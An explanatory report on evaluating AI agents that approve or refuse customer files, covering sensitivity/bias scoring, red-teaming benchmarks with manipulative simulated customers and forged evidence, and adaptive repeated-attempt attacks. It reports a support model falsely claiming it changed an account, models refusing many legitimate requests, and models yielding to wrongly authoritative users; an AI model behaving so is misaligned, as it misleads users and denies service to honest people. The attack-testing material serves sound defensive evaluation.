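The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(98%) is about 2.05. Higher sensitivity means the agent is better at telling the two kinds of file apart. Positive bias means it is reluctant to approve files, and negative bias means it approves them readily.

Agent A has a sensitivity of 2.3 and a bias of −0.9. B has a sensitivity of 1.9 and a bias of +0.7. So B is slightly worse than A at telling forged files from genuine ones, and approves fewer forgeries only because it approves fewer files overall. C has a sensitivity of 3.7 because it gets information from the source that A and B don't have.

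This helps a firm judge whether a new prompt has made its agent more discerning. Basta and colleagues used simulated users to dispute models' answers to exam-style questions, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. They then told three of the models to change an answer only if the change survived re-examination. With this instruction, the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B gave in to a user who was wrong but claimed authority fell from 97% to 11%. But the rate at which it accepted corrections from a user who was right also fell, from 99% to 38%. Llama was the only one of the three whose sensitivity improved, and part of that gain may reflect how readily it had agreed with everyone before.

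In a second study, the models worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Ministral 8B made the change without confirmation in 1.3% of conversations, so it would have looked very safe in a test with only unverified users. But it refused 50.4% of requests from verified users, and in 20.0% it told the user that it had made the change when it hadn't.

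Llama gave in to mistaken users in at least 96% of the conversations about exam questions, but it never changed an account without confirmation. A firm should therefore test its agent on the decisions it will make at work, because how the agent responds to pressure in a quiz may not predict them.

### What existing tests cover

Some tests measure whether an agent follows a firm's rules when a customer wants something else. The 2024 benchmark tau-bench gives the agent an airline's or shop's policy, a customer database and a simulated customer. Its successor, tau2-bench, mixes requests the agent must refuse with ones it must carry out, and checks the final state of the database, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026).

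The simulated customers in tau-bench don't try to manipulate the agent. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) introduces an adversarial extension, tau-break, with 50 cases in which granting the request would break the rules. The simulated customer in tau-break studies the policy before the conversation. In the airline cases, it got its way with GPT-4o in 70% of attempts, compared with 42.5% for a customer without a strategy. GPT-4o is old, but a test should still assume that some customers know the rules.

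tau-break's customers lie only in words and upload nothing. The researchers also removed the legitimate requests, so an agent that refused everyone would get a perfect score. FraudBench has the same gap for now. Four agents handled between 49% and 65% of its 107 attacks safely, but the published runs include no honest callers. Pai and Xian plan to add some, and to include an agent that always refuses as a baseline.

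Other tests give the agent a case file and treat its contents as true. *InsClaimBench* (2026) contains 3,780 synthetic motor, property and health claims in 375 families. Each family has a base claim and several versions with selected facts changed. Six models correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. On a sample of the cases, human claims experts got about 97% of the decisions right.

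In roughly half to two-thirds of the cases, depending on the model, the decision was right even though the model misjudged at least one of the underlying rules. This is another reason to score the recorded facts along with the outcome. InsClaimBench contains no forged evidence and gives the agent no source to query, but a firm could adapt its paired design by changing a fact in the customer's file and leaving the source's record unchanged.

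In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) similarly ask questions about synthetic loan files and assume the files are accurate. When they asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin, the models picked 15.7% of transfers from English names and 74.0% of transfers from non-English names. The name was the only clue in the transfer's description. A test of skepticism should therefore vary the names on otherwise identical files and report false refusals for each group of names.

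The closest match is *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026). It has 608 tasks in which a simulated fraudster uses forged images, documents, websites or videos to get money or private information from someone's personal AI agent. The tasks have four levels of difficulty. In the first two, the agent can check the fraudster's claims independently. The third restricts those checks, and in the fourth, accomplices back up the false story. The agent gets credit for verifying a claim only if it uses a tool to do so, not for saying that it will.

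Attacks succeeded against the seven models between 7.1% and 34.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate, but it also refused 32.1% of the legitimate requests in a separate set of 84 tasks. Forged content raised the attacks' average success rate from 19.9% to 29.2%, even though the agents verified more of the claims. This is evidence that forged material can persuade a model more effectively than words alone, although it doesn't isolate the effect of a document.

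The results also show that an agent can be safer without being better at spotting fakes. When He and colleagues added five safety rules to GPT-5.6-Sol's prompt, the share of attacks that succeeded on the Chinese tasks fell from 34.8% to 10.8%. Yet the model failed to recognize 63.5% of the deceptive content, up from 50.4%. For a firm, stopping attacks matters more than recognizing fakes, since an agent that checks with the clinic doesn't need to notice that a receipt is forged.

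| Test | Forged files | A source to check with | Honest requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tau-bench | No | The firm's own database | Yes |
| tau-break, by Nakash and colleagues | No | The firm's own database | No |
| FraudBench, by Pai and Xian | None described | The bank's own database | Not yet |
| *InsClaimBench* | No | No | Yes |
| MortarBench, by Toles and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Multimodal-SEA, by He and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in some tasks | Yes, in a separate set |

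Forgery-detection benchmarks test whether software recognizes a fake, not what an agent does next. As of early December 2026, no published benchmark appears to test a firm's agent that judges both genuine and forged customer uploads and can query the issuer at a cost. Insurers or banks may have private tests of this kind, but a firm without one will have to build its own.

### Why one attempt is not enough

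A customer whose claim fails can rewrite it, send another file or start a new conversation. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured the effect of repeated attempts, using simulated attackers that learned from each reply. In 945 trials, attacks on three frontier models succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt and 8% to 17% within fifteen attempts. The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth, so it could be higher with more attempts.

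These tasks mostly involved planted instructions and leaked secrets, not forged documents, so the percentages don't predict how an insurer's agent would do. But they show that a test with one attempt per case can make an agent look almost perfectly safe when it isn't.

Repeated attempts can also erase the apparent benefit of a defense. Of the three simple defenses Nakash and colleagues tried, the best repeated the relevant rules to the agent before every reply. It reduced successful attacks, but when the policy-aware customer had four attempts, the attack success rate still exceeded 80%.

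The simulated customer should remember what the agent said. On three of the tasks used by Jain and colleagues, attackers that could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 trials, while attackers that had just as many attempts but couldn't see the earlier ones succeeded in none. A test that only repeats the same message fifteen times will therefore miss most of the danger.

In another small comparison, attacks succeeded in 57% of trials when the agent had no memory of earlier attempts and in 31% when it remembered them. An insurer should therefore link a customer's new upload to their earlier ones, even if it arrives through another channel. It should also test the agent with and without this link, since a dishonest customer may avoid it by using someone else's name for the next attempt.

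The right number of attempts depends on how many a real customer could make. If the insurer passes a claim to a person after three contradicted documents, testers can stop there for that claim, but they should also try new claims from the same customer. If nothing limits attempts, testers should continue until more attempts produce no new failures, or report that the failure rate was still rising when they stopped.

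### A test plan

The 100 genuine files in the scoring example are too few to judge Agent A. It refused two of them, but its true rate of false refusals could plausibly be between about 0.6% and 7%. Among the 10,000 files, it would then refuse roughly 50 to 690 honest people.

With 95% confidence, the firm would need about 3,000 genuine files to measure a 2% rate of false alarms to within half a percentage point, and about 460 forged files to measure a 5% rate of false acceptances to within two points. If the agent approves no forgeries, the true rate of false acceptances could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of forged files, so the firm would need 300 of them to claim a rate below 1%.

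These figures hold only if the files are independent. Ten versions of one receipt provide less information than ten different receipts, so the firm should count each family of related files once when it calculates the margin of error. It can build the genuine set from past cases that the source has confirmed, with personal details replaced. The test should run on a copy of the firm's systems with simulated sources, so that the agent can't pay a test claim or contact a real clinic.

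Before anyone sees the results, the firm should write down how many false acceptances, false refusals, queries and referrals to staff it will tolerate per 10,000 files. It should also score simple agents that approve everything, refuse everything or query everything. If the real agent doesn't beat them when each outcome is weighted by what it costs the firm, the firm doesn't need it. Experienced staff should also work through a sample of the cases, because a few will have the wrong answer marked as correct.

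Test files can't include every trick customers will use, so the firm should keep auditing real decisions after launch. Ordinary code should pick a random sample of approvals and refusals, and staff should ask the source about each one, even if the agent already has. When possible, they should use a different source, such as the card company instead of the clinic.

Staff need a large sample of approvals because forgeries are rare among them. About 0.8% of Agent A's approvals are forgeries. If staff check 1,000 approvals with the source, they can expect about 28 mismatches, of which only about 8 will be forgeries. As with the random checks on small claims, staff need to follow up each mismatch before counting it as a failure.

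Auditing refusals reveals problems much faster. About 62% of the people A refuses are honest, as are 95% of those B refuses. Auditing even 50 refusals would show that something is badly wrong with either agent, and the insurer could then pay the honest people in the sample. A firm that audited only paid claims would never find these customers.

**Retesting.** The firm should retest the agent whenever its model, prompt, reasoning setting, tools or rules change. It should ask its supplier to announce model updates in advance, and run the old and new versions on the same cases. It should compare each error rate separately, because accuracy can stay the same while behavior changes a lot, as the comparison between A and B shows.

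The simulated customers need to start afresh with each new model and adapt to its replies, rather than replay old attacks. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of messages, the sequences worked again 67.2% of the time against the same model but only 11.8% of the time against other models. A new model may therefore resist nearly all the old attacks and still have weaknesses of its own.

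Test results also depend on who plays the customer. Against each model tested, three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful messages as the best attacker alone, though they made three times as many attempts. A firm can have several models play the customer, and add people who know the business, since some models refuse to play a fraudster convincingly. It should also hide some cases from the developers, because if they adjust the prompt until the agent passes every case they can see, only the hidden cases will show whether it has improved.
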